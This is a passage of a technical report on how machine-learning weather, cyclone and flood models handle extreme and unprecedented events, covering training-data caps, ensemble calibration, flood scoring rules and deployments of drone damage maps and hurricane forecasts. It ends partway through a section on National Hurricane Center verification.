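Averaging cannot explain all of HRES's advantage, though. If HRES picked one of the possible outcomes at random, it would forecast 34°C or 42°C with equal probability. On days that reached 42°C, its squared error would be 64 or 0, an average of 32, compared with 16 for a forecast of the average, 38°C. To beat the average forecast on record days, HRES must forecast extremes more often than they occur, contain information that the other forecasts lack, or be compared with models whose forecasts fall short of the true average.

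Some evidence suggests that HRES forecasts too many extremes. In the 2022 comparison by Biegert and colleagues, HRES forecast extremes more often than the machine-learning models did, and its errors were mainly false alarms. The evidence is mixed on how well the forecasts separate dangerous days from ordinary ones. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) converted each single-value 2020 forecast from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and HRES into a probability distribution, based on what had happened after similar forecasts. The only condition was that a higher forecast could not lead to a lower distribution. This step removes consistent bias, such as a tendency to run cool, so the final score measures how well the forecasts make that separation.

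On this measure, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, including rainfall, and for every type of record and lead time. Zhang and colleagues had left out rainfall because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional biases. So GraphCast's forecasts for record days could be too low but still higher than its forecasts for other days, which is useful to a forecaster who knows they run low. In a similar comparison for 2022, however, HRES was best at short lead times.

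The conversion would not help forecasters issue warnings in advance, because it used outcomes from the same year it scored. If researchers fit it to earlier years instead, its distributions contain only values from those years. When those years are part of the archive that defines the records, the conversion always gives a new record zero probability.

### Shared errors and the limits of the record test

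Forecasters are often more confident when several models agree. Zhang and colleagues tested how independent the machine-learning models' forecasts are by comparing whether each model forecast a record at each place and time. These record forecasts were positively correlated across models, and the researchers conclude that the models tend to make errors on the same events, possibly because they learned from the same data.

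The correlation is weaker evidence than this conclusion suggests, because any two models with some skill will agree on many records just by both being right. A better test would be how often the other models also missed the records that one model missed.

Agreement among the machine-learning models would be weak reassurance even if their errors were independent, because misses accounted for most of their error in the 2022 comparison. Suppose that three models each miss 70% of records. A forecaster who waited for at least one of them to forecast a record would get no warning of between about 34% of records, if the misses were independent, and 70%, if they overlapped completely.

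The record test covers only two years, and its records come from a much smaller number of independent events. In Tandon (2026), *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, the climate researcher Leonardo Olivetti describes the three models as an older generation. Zhang and colleagues expected newer probabilistic models to have similar trouble because they train on the same historical data. But Wessel and colleagues found that 9% to 21% of the 2022 heat records were above every member of two newer machine-learning ensembles, compared with 39% to 45% for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

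### Cyclones removed from the training data

The record test compared finished models, so it cannot fully separate a cap caused by missing training examples from the effect of averaging. An experiment can separate them by changing only the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* with FourCastNet, an early machine-learning weather model that takes less compute to train than later ones.

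The researchers measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. They trained one version of the model on all the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. For a second, they removed every moment at which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which took out a quarter of the data and nearly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the three strongest categories. For a third, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong cyclones, to test whether having less data matters by itself. For two more, they removed the strong cyclones of only one ocean basin, the western Pacific in one version and the North Atlantic in the other.

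Sun and colleagues trained each version five times from different random weights, for 25 models in total. Training each model took about a week on four data-centre processors. They tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose central pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hectopascals. Each model started from 51 slightly different estimates of the initial weather, so the five models of each version together produced 255 forecasts from each starting time.

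Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 140 kilometres per hour in a day in 2023, illustrates the result. Almost all the forecasts from the version trained on the full data, and from the version trained with data removed at random, reached a pressure below 970 hectopascals, though about a day late. All the forecasts from the version trained without strong cyclones first weakened the storm, then strengthened it slowly, and stayed above 980 hectopascals for the whole five days, forecasting a moderate Category 3 storm.

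The same happened across the 20 cyclones. When a forecast began a day after the storm's pressure had fallen below 988 hectopascals, the version trained without strong cyclones weakened the storm, raising its pressure back towards values in the training data. None of its forecasts reached the lowest observed pressures. A few fell to 970 hectopascals, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

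This is stronger evidence for a cap than the record test. All the versions used the same training objective, so all of them smoothed forecasts towards an average, but those with strong cyclones in their training data still forecast Category 5 storms fairly well. The cap in this experiment was soft, since forecasts went a little below 988 hectopascals.

The strongest tropical storm left in the experiment's training data was also at least 18 hectopascals weaker than any test storm, a much larger gap than the one between a typical new record and the old one. Sun and colleagues expect other models to have the same limitation because these models learn in a similar way, but the researchers tested only one model and one kind of extreme.

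### Learning from other regions

The versions trained without one ocean's strong cyclones did much better in that ocean than the version trained without strong cyclones from any ocean. They predicted that every test storm would strengthen, and many of their forecasts had pressures well below 970 hectopascals. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the version trained without strong Pacific cyclones did about as well as the version trained on all the data. Sun and colleagues did not expect this, because the inputs indirectly reveal a storm's location and the model could have tied what it learned to particular places.

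Even the version trained without strong tropical cyclones had many examples of pressure below 988 hectopascals, from winter storms outside the tropics. These did not help it forecast a Category 5 cyclone, because wind and pressure are related differently in the two kinds of storm. Winter storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw it from the heat that condensing water vapour releases.

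Models may forecast some unprecedented events better than others because some require only translocation, in which a model applies to one region what it learned from equally strong, physically similar events in another. Others require extrapolation, in which the model must forecast an event stronger than any similar one in its training data.

*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a square of about 100 by 100 kilometres around the city peaked at 60 millimetres in 12 hours, and the highest value in the training data was 33. GraphCast forecast 55 millimetres five days ahead and about 41 millimetres eight days ahead. FuXi forecast only about 25 millimetres five days ahead but 44 one day ahead, so both models could exceed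 the local maximum in the training data.

These forecasts were accurate when judged against ERA5, which smooths local downpours. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier) reports that Dubai Airport recorded 144 millimetres in 24 hours and that the highest reading in the country was 259.5 millimetres. A town planning its drainage would need the station values.

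Translocation could explain GraphCast's success, because the training data contained many similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with at least as much rain. To find out whether the network could have used them, Sun and colleagues calculated how strongly each input on the globe affected the forecast rainfall in Dubai six hours later. Nearby inputs mattered most, but inputs from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific also had some influence. This shows that the network combines information from distant places, but it doesn't establish that the network learned about Dubai from storms there. Retraining GraphCast without those storms would test this directly, but the researchers considered it too expensive.

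The five heaviest comparable storms of 2020 to 2023 in the northern mid-latitudes each brought about 90 to 100 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts underestimated them, peaking at 30 to 60 millimetres, although its training data included a similar storm with 126 millimetres. Selecting the heaviest storms after the fact exaggerates the shortfall, just as selecting record temperatures does.

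Sun and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail. Heavy rain falls in small areas, so a forecast that blurs fine detail underestimates the peak. This could explain why FuXi got much closer to Dubai's rainfall one day ahead than five days ahead. The storm was equally rare in both cases, but FuXi's forecasts become much smoother at longer lead times.

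Rarity alone does not determine how accurately a model forecasts an event. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasts of the paths of 104 Pacific cyclones by Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's physics-based model. Pangu-Weather's errors were on average 13.5% smaller than the ECMWF model's for the 83 storms with ordinary paths, but 9.4% larger for the 14 that turned suddenly. For the seven storms that moved in loops, an even rarer pattern, its errors were 32.9% smaller. The groups of unusual storms are small, but they show that a test on record values can miss other ways in which an event may be unusual.

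### What the safeguards would have shown

A single-valued forecast does not show whether the model is near the upper limit of what it can predict. If a town's record is 40°C, a forecast of 39°C looks the same whether the model is accurate or should have predicted 44°C. Sun and colleagues write that the version trained without strong cyclones gave "no signal that its forecast is inaccurate". Its scores did not reveal the problem either, because it matched the full version on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones.

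The cyclone experiment also serves as a test of the deep ensemble, since the five models in each version differed only in their random starting weights. For Hurricane Lee, running five models from 51 starting states produced 255 forecasts, none of which went below 980 hectopascals. Anyone who read the spread of these forecasts as uncertainty would have judged a Category 5 storm almost impossible. The models' training data all lacked the same examples, so their agreement reflected that gap.

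An ensemble made by varying a machine-learning model's starting state will also be too narrow if the variations are tiny. In a physics-based model, tiny differences in the starting weather grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that they grow much more slowly in machine-learning models. With larger starting differences, the two kinds of model spread out similarly, so anyone building an ensemble this way has to choose the size of the differences carefully. Changing their size does not remove a cap on the model's forecasts.

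An OOD detector might have helped with some of the cyclone forecasts, though nobody tried one. Forecasts that began after a storm's pressure had fallen below 988 hectopascals started from a state absent from the tropics in the reduced training data. A detector that compared pressure with the global range would have missed this because the data included winter storms with pressures that low, while one that considered pressure together with latitude or wind might have caught it. Forecasts that began a day earlier started from a weak cyclone that no check on the input could have distinguished from the many in the data that never became so strong.

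Checking forecasts against the laws of physics would not have exposed the problem either. In a real cyclone, the inward pull of low pressure nearly balances the outward forces on the rotating air. The full version of FourCastNet forecast the storms fairly well, but within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre it broke this balance about as badly as the version trained without strong cyclones.

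A forecaster can still use a capped forecast by treating a value close to the record as a warning. This depends on knowing how often the record was broken after similar past forecasts, and few places have enough cases to estimate that. Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based models alongside machine-learning ones. The two are not fully independent, because ERA5 comes from an earlier version of ECMWF's physics-based model. But a physics-based model has no built-in limit at the training record, so when it forecasts a record and the machine-learning models do not, the disagreement is a reason to look more closely. The disagreement is not enough to order an evacuation, since false alarms dominated HRES's errors in the 2022 comparison.

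## Ensemble forecasts tested on tropical cyclones and river floods

An ensemble lets forecasters estimate the probability of a record-breaking event by counting the members in which it happens, which they can't do with a single-valued forecast. Each member is one possible outcome instead of an average of many, so an ensemble need not smooth away extremes. The newest learned weather models produce ensembles directly, and researchers have compared their tropical cyclone forecasts with those of the leading physics-based ensemble.

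### How weather models generate many futures

ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, IFS-ENS, runs one model 50 times. Each run starts from a slightly different estimate of the current weather and randomly varies parameters inside the model. A few days into the forecast, the predicted positions of a storm can differ by hundreds of kilometres between runs.

Varying the starting weather works less well for learned models because tiny differences grow slowly in them. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, made an ensemble by varying the starting weather for GraphCast, a model that produces a single forecast. The ensemble was consistently overconfident, even after they added extra variation. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the slow growth to training data that leave out small, fast processes. When they ran Pangu-Weather in steps of one hour instead of 24, small differences grew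 almost as they do in a physics-based model, but the forecasts stayed skilful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. Newer models add randomness at every step of the forecast instead.

GenCast, from Google DeepMind, uses diffusion, the method behind many image generators. To forecast 12 hours ahead, a neural network starts with random noise and refines it repeatedly, using the current weather and the weather 12 hours earlier, until it resembles a realistic change in the weather. GenCast adds this change to the current state, and 30 such steps produce a 15-day forecast. Each ensemble member uses different noise and starts from slightly different weather.

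FourCastNet 3 (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) needs only one pass through its network for each six-hour step. Its randomness comes from an extra input of noise patterns that vary in size and duration. Training compares 16 ensemble members at a time with ERA5, using the CRPS at each location.

An ensemble can have a good CRPS at each location and still produce unrealistic maps. Suppose a storm will soak either the north valley or the south valley, with equal probability. In a correct ensemble, half the members have rain only in the north and half only in the south. Another ensemble might be split equally among rain in both valleys, in neither, only in the north, and only in the south. Each valley still has a 50% chance of rain, so the CRPS is the same, but an agency with one rescue team would plan differently. Bonev and colleagues therefore add a second training term that compares the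 forecasts with ERA5 at every spatial scale.

FGN, also from Google DeepMind, uses four separately trained networks, as in a deep ensemble, to represent epistemic uncertainty (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025, *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*). To represent aleatoric uncertainty, 32 random numbers adjust each network's internal calculations at every step. The same 32 numbers affect the whole globe, which may be why FGN's maps are realistic even though it was trained on scores calculated separately for each location.

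FGN's training compares two members, x₁ and x₂, with the true value y:

score = ½ (|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½ |x₁ − x₂|

The score is 0 if the truth lies between the two members, and otherwise it is the distance from the truth to the nearer one. If the true wind speed is 50 metres per second, two members that both forecast 40 score 10, while members at 40 and 52 score 0. Widening the distribution does not by itself improve the score, because the members vary independently and a distribution that is too wide often puts both of them far from the truth on the same side.

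Learned ensembles also take less computing time. FourCastNet 3 and FGN each produce a 15-day member in about a minute on a single chip, and GenCast takes about 8 minutes, while an IFS-ENS member takes about an hour on 96 processors. Larger ensembles are more likely to include rare outcomes. If an outcome has a 1% chance, there is about a 61% chance that none of 50 independent members will include it (0.99^50), compared with less than 0.01% for 1,000 members. But adding members doesn't help with outcomes the model cannot produce, such as the Category 5 storms that FourCastNet failed to forecast after training without strong cyclones.

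### Spread and the rank histogram

Spread measures how far an ensemble's members lie from their average, usually as a standard deviation. A reliable ensemble's spread should match the typical error of that average over many forecasts. If four members forecast peak winds of 40, 42, 43 and 45 metres per second, their spread is about 2 metres per second. If the ensemble average is typically wrong by 6, the ratio of spread to error is about one third, and the ensemble is much too narrow. A ratio above 1 means it is too wide.

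A rank histogram gives more detail by counting how often the observed wind falls in each place among the members, sorted from weakest to strongest for each storm. With four members, there are five possible places, from below all of them to above all of them. In the example, the observed wind of 50 metres per second is above all four members, so it takes the fifth place. If the observation is statistically indistinguishable from the members, each place is equally likely and should occur about 20 times over 100 storms.

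If the counts were instead 33, 12, 10, 12 and 33, the histogram would be U-shaped and the ensemble too narrow, since the truth would fall outside it in 66 storms instead of the expected 40 or so. Counts of 6, 10, 14, 20 and 50 would mean the forecast winds are usually too weak. A hump in the middle would mean the ensemble is too wide.

A U shape can also come from combining storms with different forecast errors. If an ensemble has the right width but is too weak for half the storms and too strong for the other half, the observed intensity will often fall above the ensemble in the first group and below it in the second.

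In the developers' tests, all three learned ensembles had spread close to their typical error. FourCastNet 3's spread was slightly too wide for the first day and then too narrow for a time. These results average over the whole globe, and cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of grid points in climate simulations. An ensemble could therefore be badly calibrated in every cyclone and still have a nearly flat global rank histogram.

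### Tracks of 178 cyclones

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested ensemble forecasts on 178 tropical cyclones with winds of at least 64 knots (about 33 metres per second). For 125 storms from 2021 to 2023, they ran versions of GenCast and FourCastNet 3 trained only on ERA5. For 53 storms from 2025, they used archived forecasts from FGN and a later version of GenCast, both of which Google had trained further on ECMWF's operational analyses. Each 15-day forecast began about 12 hours before the storm's first wind report.

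To score the tracks, the researchers turned the ensemble members' storm positions at each time into a smooth probability map and found the probability density at the storm's actual position. An ensemble scores well when it gives high probability to the right place, whereas the error of the average track doesn't measure the spread among members. For Typhoon Bualoi in 2025, the IFS-ENS members split into several clusters, so the average could have fallen where no member put the storm.

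The table compares each learned ensemble with IFS-ENS over the same period. The density column converts the difference in average log scores into a ratio.

| Storms | Ensemble | Storms with a better track score than IFS-ENS | Density at the true position, relative to IFS-ENS | Members containing the storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | GenCast | 68% | 1.2 times | 75% |
| 2021–2023 | FourCastNet 3 | 58% | 1.1 times | 74% |
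| 2021–2023 | IFS-ENS | | | 72% |
| 2025 | FGN | about 90% | 2.5 times | 79% |
| 2025 | GenCast, later version | 78% | 1.7 times | 78% |
| 2025 | IFS-ENS | | | 66% |

FGN's advantage over the physics-based ensemble is large. The 90% figure is based on 41 storms, because the researchers excluded storms that appeared in too few ensemble members. If the storms are independent, the figure is consistent with a true share of about 77% to 97%. But all 41 come from one season, and their tracks may depend on weather patterns particular to that year.

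In 2025, IFS-ENS had the worst track score in every storm category and ocean basin. FGN and GenCast also improved on its CRPS for wind, pressure and other variables, and the improvement was larger around cyclones than over the whole globe.

The test includes only cyclones that formed and reached hurricane strength, so it does not count forecast storms that never formed. An ensemble that produced too many cyclones would have an advantage in the last column of the table. As in the forecaster's dilemma, a fair test of forecasts of storm formation must also include quiet periods.

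Chalumeau and colleagues cite TCBench, another 2026 benchmark, in which the US physics-based ensemble had better track scores than the learned ensembles it covered. TCBench used different models, seasons and scoring rules, so the two rankings do not directly contradict each other, but they do show that the advantage is specific to particular models.

### Weak winds and narrow ensembles

The 2025 versions of FGN and GenCast both underestimated the strongest winds at short and intermediate lead times, by similar amounts. IFS-ENS stayed within 10% of the reference, ECMWF's operational analysis. The gap shrank at longer lead times, but many storms had faded by then.

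The shortfall against real winds is probably larger, because reference data on a quarter-degree grid smooth out a storm's core. ERA5 underestimates peak winds more than the operational analysis does. Even after further training, the winds and pressures in FGN and GenCast stayed closer to ERA5's than to the analysis's, which suggests the earlier training on ERA5 still influenced the forecasts. Retraining a model without ERA5 would test this, but Chalumeau and colleagues did not.

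The rank histograms cover wind speed at every grid point around each storm. One set uses the strongest wind at each point over the whole forecast. In 2025, FGN and GenCast both had U-shaped histograms for this maximum wind, and the true value was above all the ensemble members more often than below all of them. Both ensembles therefore had too little spread and forecast winds that were somewhat too weak. The same pattern appeared at intermediate lead times.

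The true value should exceed every member of a calibrated 49-member ensemble only about 2% of the time. Chalumeau and colleagues plot how far the ensembles exceeded this rate but do not give a single summary figure. Because points in the same storm are not independent, the histograms provide less evidence than the same number of independent points would.

IFS-ENS had the opposite problem in 2025, with a hump in the middle of its histograms indicating too much spread. This may be partly because the test treats the operational analysis as exact. Price and colleagues note that scoring against a single analysis favours ensembles that are too narrow at short lead times, because it ignores uncertainty about the starting weather.

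For the earlier storms, the results depended on the reference data. IFS-ENS winds were often too strong compared with ERA5, which Chalumeau and colleagues attribute to weak winds in ERA5 rather than forecast error. The GenCast and FourCastNet 3 ensembles had too little spread even compared with ERA5, and GenCast's winds were too weak.

### How a forecast can get the place right and the strength wrong

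A cyclone moves mainly with the broad winds around it, which extend over hundreds or thousands of kilometres. A quarter-degree grid represents these winds well, but the storm's strongest winds often blow within a few tens of kilometres of its centre, an area that the grid covers with only a few cells. A model can therefore learn where storms go from such data, even though the data understate how strong storms become.

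Blurring alone does not explain FGN's weak winds, because its forecasts had more fine detail than the operational analysis over the whole globe. The forecast storms were less intense than real storms, but their relation between wind and pressure was realistic. Winds were stronger in storms with lower pressure, with a rank correlation of −0.83 for FGN, −0.84 for GenCast and −0.88 for the operational analysis.

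Ensemble members that placed a storm farther from its true position also tended to have larger intensity errors, but the two errors were only moderately related, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.50 for the learned models in 2025. Members with equally accurate tracks had very different intensity errors, so accurate track forecasts are weak evidence of accurate intensity forecasts.

Evacuation decisions depend on where and when a storm will hit and how dangerous it will be. A better track forecast helps with the place and time, but a model that makes winds too weak can underestimate the danger even when the track is perfect. Suppose 20 of 49 ensemble members take a storm directly over a town. If the winds were right, all 20 would bring hurricane-force winds of at least 33 metres per second, and the forecast probability would be 41%. If the model makes winds too weak and only five members reach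 that threshold, the probability falls to 10%, and an official who orders evacuation at 20% would not act.

Errors in wind speed matter even more for damage, because the force on a wall or roof grows with the square of the speed. If a forecast gives 51 metres per second for a wind of 60, the speed is 15% too low, but the force is 28% too low, and the storm is forecast as Category 3 instead of Category 4. A utility relying on that forecast would send repair crews to the right place, but too few of them.

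Forecasters can combine systems, for example by taking a storm's track from FGN and its intensity from a physics-based model. They can also correct the winds statistically, using past differences between forecasts and observations. This correction requires enough strong past storms, and a storm stronger than all of them would again require extrapolation.

### Do learned models fail at extremes?

FGN forecast the positions of hurricane-strength storms better than IFS-ENS and placed their strongest winds and lowest pressures more accurately, which contradicts the general claim that learned models fail at extremes. Learned models do not necessarily perform poorly on other hazards either, since two newer learned ensembles missed fewer of the 2022 heat records than ECMWF's ensemble did.

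The evidence supports the narrower claim that learned models tend to understate the severity of extreme events. The ensembles forecast cyclones that were too weak, and the single-valued models in the record test also forecast values that were too mild. Averaging explains part of the problem in single-valued models, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the ensembles avoid that averaging and still understated severity.

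The cyclone test also does not establish how well the learned models perform beyond their training range. Their training data covered decades and included many strong cyclones, and the researchers chose storms by a fixed wind threshold, regardless of whether they broke a record. The results are therefore evidence about rare events with precedents in the training data, and they do not contradict the FourCastNet experiment, which removed those precedents.

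### River-flood models and their probability distributions

River-flood models usually produce a probability distribution directly, without running an ensemble of possible futures. The first version of Google's global model uses a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which processes the past year's weather day by day and carries a running summary forward. Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts*, describe its output as an asymmetric Laplace distribution for each day's flow. This distribution has a single peak and falls exponentially at different rates above and below it. The network widens or narrows the distribution from day to day.

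The distribution's upper tail is always exponential, as in the case ξ = 0 in extreme value theory. If a river's forecast errors have a heavier tail, the forecast probability of the largest floods will be too low unless the network widens the distribution enough on those days.

Version 2 (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026, *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*) uses a mixture of several such distributions. This allows more varied shapes, such as two peaks when a flood may or may not occur. Its rain forecasts come from GraphCast and HRES, which each provide a single forecast. If a cyclone might soak either of two valleys, the network therefore has no set of alternative storms as input. It can only widen the distribution based on how wrong similar rain forecasts were in the past.

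Most published scores measure how well a single number from each forecast distribution matches river observations, and do not test the distribution itself. Nearing and colleagues used the median, averaged over three networks, while Cohen and colleagues used the mean.

Version 2 performed well on ordinary flows. On rivers with gauges in the training data, its forecasts six days ahead matched or beat the first version's estimates for the current day. Using GraphCast's rain forecasts improved the correlation between forecast and observed flow but made the forecasts less variable. This resembles the cyclone result, with better timing and weaker extremes, although Cohen and colleagues did not measure errors at flood peaks.

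### Scores on the rarest floods

A 10-year flood is a flow that a river exceeds once in ten years on average. Nearing and colleagues compared the first version of Google's model with the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), the European Union's physics-based flood model, on floods with return periods of up to 10 years. In same-day estimates, Google's model had the higher F1 score at 70% of gauges for 2-year floods and at 49% for 10-year floods. It matched or beat GloFAS at 76% of gauges for 10-year floods.

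Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, scored the same model on rarer floods and questioned two of the original evaluation's scoring rules. The first set flood levels separately for the model and the gauge, so the model could get credit for a 10-year flood in its own simulated history even if the forecast flow was well below the real 10-year level. The second counted a forecast as correct if the flood came within two days of the predicted date. The stricter rules use the observed flood level and require the flood to come on the predicted day.

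The table gives the results for estimates of the current day, with all rivers combined.

| Flood | Floods detected, original rules | Flood forecasts correct, original rules | Floods detected, strict rules | Flood forecasts correct, strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year | 34% | 32% | 6% | 7% |
| 50-year | 21% | 21% | 5% | 2% |
| 100-year | 14% | 17% | 6% | 1% |

Under the strict rules, the model's F1 score was below 0.03 for 50-year floods and below 0.02 for 100-year floods. Li and colleagues conclude that it was not ready for warnings of extreme floods. GloFAS did worse under both sets of rules, though Li and colleagues point out that many regions have local forecasting models that would be a harder comparison.

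The strict rules probably understate how useful the model would be to a careful user. If the model consistently forecasts 30% too little water on one river, a forecaster can lower the warning level there. If a river crosses its flood level just before midnight and the model forecasts this just after, the strict rules can count both a miss and a false alarm. When results are combined across rivers, a few where the model forecasts far too much water can also produce most of the false alarms. But the original rules are too generous for a steep river that floods within hours, and even under those rules, the model missed 86% of 100-year floods.

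Later models have not settled the question. *AIFL* (2026) describes a global model that predicts a single flow for each day, without a probability distribution, and scores it on floods with return periods of up to 50 years. *Hapi* (2026) reports scores for 200-year and 500-year floods in the contiguous United States. One day ahead, the best method was to assume that today's flow would continue, with F1 scores of 0.46 for 200-year floods and 0.43 for 500-year floods. A large flood often lasts more than a day, so this method can score well without predicting when a flood will begin. Hapi scored highest two and three days ahead, but its lead at two days was only 0.001 for 500-year floods.

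The 500-year levels are also uncertain because they come from fitting a Gumbel distribution, which has an exponential tail, to 44 years of annual maximum flows. This extrapolates to a return period about 11 times the length of the record. If the true tail is heavier, the real 500-year flood is larger than the level used in the test.

Reviewers have asked Google to test its forecast probabilities directly. In the public review of *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (2026), the referee Wenzhong Li asked for the coverage of the model's prediction ranges. The hydrologists Oliver Konold and Karsten Schulz suggested checking how often the day's highest flow exceeds the upper end of the forecast distribution. They also warned that the model's forecasts might be capped, citing research in which the internal limits of LSTM networks kept forecasts below the highest flow in the training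 data.

Cohen and colleagues tested forecasts on 1,222 rivers over eight years, or 9,776 river-years. If flood risk stayed constant, those rivers should have had about 98 hundred-year floods. Checking the forecast ranges against these floods could reveal a serious shortfall in coverage, but there are too few floods to confirm 99% coverage.

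## Systems used in real emergencies

During an emergency, nobody can yet compare a model's output with the truth, so responders depend on whatever uncertainty information comes with it and on the people who check the output before anyone acts. There are detailed public accounts of damage maps that a research team made from drone images after two hurricanes, and of the learned weather models that the US National Hurricane Center began using in 2025.

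### Drone damage maps at Hurricanes Debby and Helene

Drone crews at recent disasters have delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes of images a day, more than specialists could send out of the disaster area or look through in time. Manzini and colleagues built a system to grade building damage in such images, and the State of Florida used it after Hurricane Debby in August 2024 and Hurricane Helene the following month. Software stitches the photographs into one map, and a neural network then gives every pixel a damage grade. The system adds up the pixel grades inside each building's outline, taken from existing map data, to produce one label per building.

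The researchers trained eight networks on 17,624 buildings from six disasters and tested them on 4,092 buildings from four others. They compared the networks by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five damage categories, which weights rare and common categories equally. The best network scored 0.511, compared with 0.175 for random labels, and two of the eight did no better than chance. The researchers used scores on these same four disasters to choose which network to deploy, so 0.511 probably overestimates its performance on a new disaster a little.

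The system graded 222 buildings after Debby and 193 after Helene in about 18 minutes of total computing time. Members of the research team ran it remotely and checked every output by hand before passing it to emergency managers. They reasoned that disasters naturally produce OOD data and that human oversight is the only practical safeguard for now. They left automatic flagging of the model's likely errors to future work.

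The managers did receive some confidence information. In the companion paper *Challenges and Research Directions*, Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025) describe sending them maps with coloured buildings, files of locations and damage grades, and bar charts of the model's confidence scores for each grade. These charts summarise all the buildings with the same grade, so a manager can't use them to decide which house to check first. The paper is not an accuracy study and does not test whether the confidence scores matched the share of correct labels.

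The clearest OOD input arose after Helene, when a weak wireless connection led the field crew to shrink its images of Dekle Beach, a community on the Florida coast, to send them sooner. Each pixel then covered about 25 centimetres of ground, compared with less than 2 in that week's images of the town of Mayo. The researchers judged the resulting labels invalid and withheld them. When they later ran the model on the full-resolution images, 82.6% of the labels changed. People caught this problem, but a simple rule that rejects images with the wrong pixel size would have caught it too. The 415 buildings probably include the ones at Dekle Beach, because the amount of imagery the team counts for Helene equals the Mayo and Dekle Beach files combined. If so, some of the 415 labels never reached a manager.

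A second problem was that the building outlines often did not line up with the images. The researchers corrected 46 outlines at Dekle Beach by hand and compared the model's labels before and after. The labels differed for 18 buildings (39.1%). This comparison measured how often labels changed, and a label can change from one wrong grade to another, so it does not establish the performance loss of at least 39.1% that the deployment paper reports. The sample was also small and came from one place. On the four test disasters, where the researchers had labels to score against, misaligned outlines lowered the macro F1 only from 0.511 to 0.492.

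Computing took up little of the wait. Images took about a day to reach the researchers' computers after each flight. Once, after Hurricane Helene, a crew delivered the finished map to emergency managers by hand, and the system could not run until the crews had left the field. Manzini and colleagues expect that running the model where the drones land would let managers make decisions at least a day sooner, but they have not yet measured how the system affects a response.

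### How responders used the labels

*A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025) describes a similar network that labelled roads after the same two hurricanes. The network processed a map of about 3 square miles in 5 minutes on a desktop computer. Practitioners immediately inspected the roads marked as damaged but largely ignored those marked clear, so they could tolerate false alarms far better than misses.

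Suppose 20 of 100 road segments are damaged, and the model flags 15 of them and 10 clear ones. Practitioners check the 25 flagged segments and soon discover the 10 false alarms. Nobody checks the other 75, so an ambulance driver may be the first to find the five damaged segments among them. An uncertainty estimate would therefore be most useful on the "clear" labels, where it could identify a few more roads to check.

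Responders showed little interest in accuracy figures. Manzini and colleagues trained 91 practitioners from 57 agencies to use the building system, and the practitioners asked only one question about model evaluation. They mostly wanted to know whether the outputs would fit their existing work and file formats. Of the 21 who answered a survey afterwards, nine expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season, eleven said maybe and one said no. Manzini and colleagues conclude that developers need measures closer to what responders care about, such as the speed and quality of decisions. The training also covered the direction of the model's usual errors, a rough form of uncertainty information that people can understand without statistics.

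### Satellite damage maps

Manzini and colleagues found two formally documented uses of learned damage models on satellite images during a disaster, one after the 2023 earthquake in Turkey and one after the tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi, that year. Both used convolutional networks. The Rolling Fork model was a U-Net that started from weights pretrained on ImageNet photographs. Other teams have probably used such models without publishing an account, so the published record may overrepresent the uses that went well.

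Some of the researchers behind the 2023 maps now work on HASTE, Microsoft's damage-mapping platform. An analyst labels buildings in each new scene and can hold some of them back to measure the map's accuracy on the actual disaster. A model trained in advance doesn't come with this check. If the map is right on all 30 held-back buildings, its true accuracy on similar buildings is probably at least 90%, by the same calculation as for flood ranges. The labels come from the same satellite image as the map, so the check would miss any damage that the image doesn't show.

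### Learned models at the National Hurricane Center

The National Hurricane Center forecasts the position and strongest wind of each storm in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific up to five days ahead, and issues a new forecast every six hours. Its operations chief, Dan Brown, told AFP that it began using machine-learning models in operations in late June 2025 (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, The Straits Times, 2026). The models come from Google DeepMind, ECMWF and the US National Weather Service.

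DeepMind's cyclone model uses the same method as FGN, whose gridded winds were too weak in the benchmark on 178 cyclones. The version for hurricane forecasters also learned from a database of nearly 5,000 past storms, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026). In Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry explains that the recorded peak winds act like extra grid points, so the model does not have to infer a storm's strength from smoothed maps. ECMWF's learned model, which relied on ERA5, forecast storm tracks very well in 2025 but had essentially no skill at intensity.

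*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the official forecasts of 2025 with the average of DeepMind's ensemble. The table gives average errors for the cases when both were available, with winds in knots (1 knot is 1.85 kilometres per hour).

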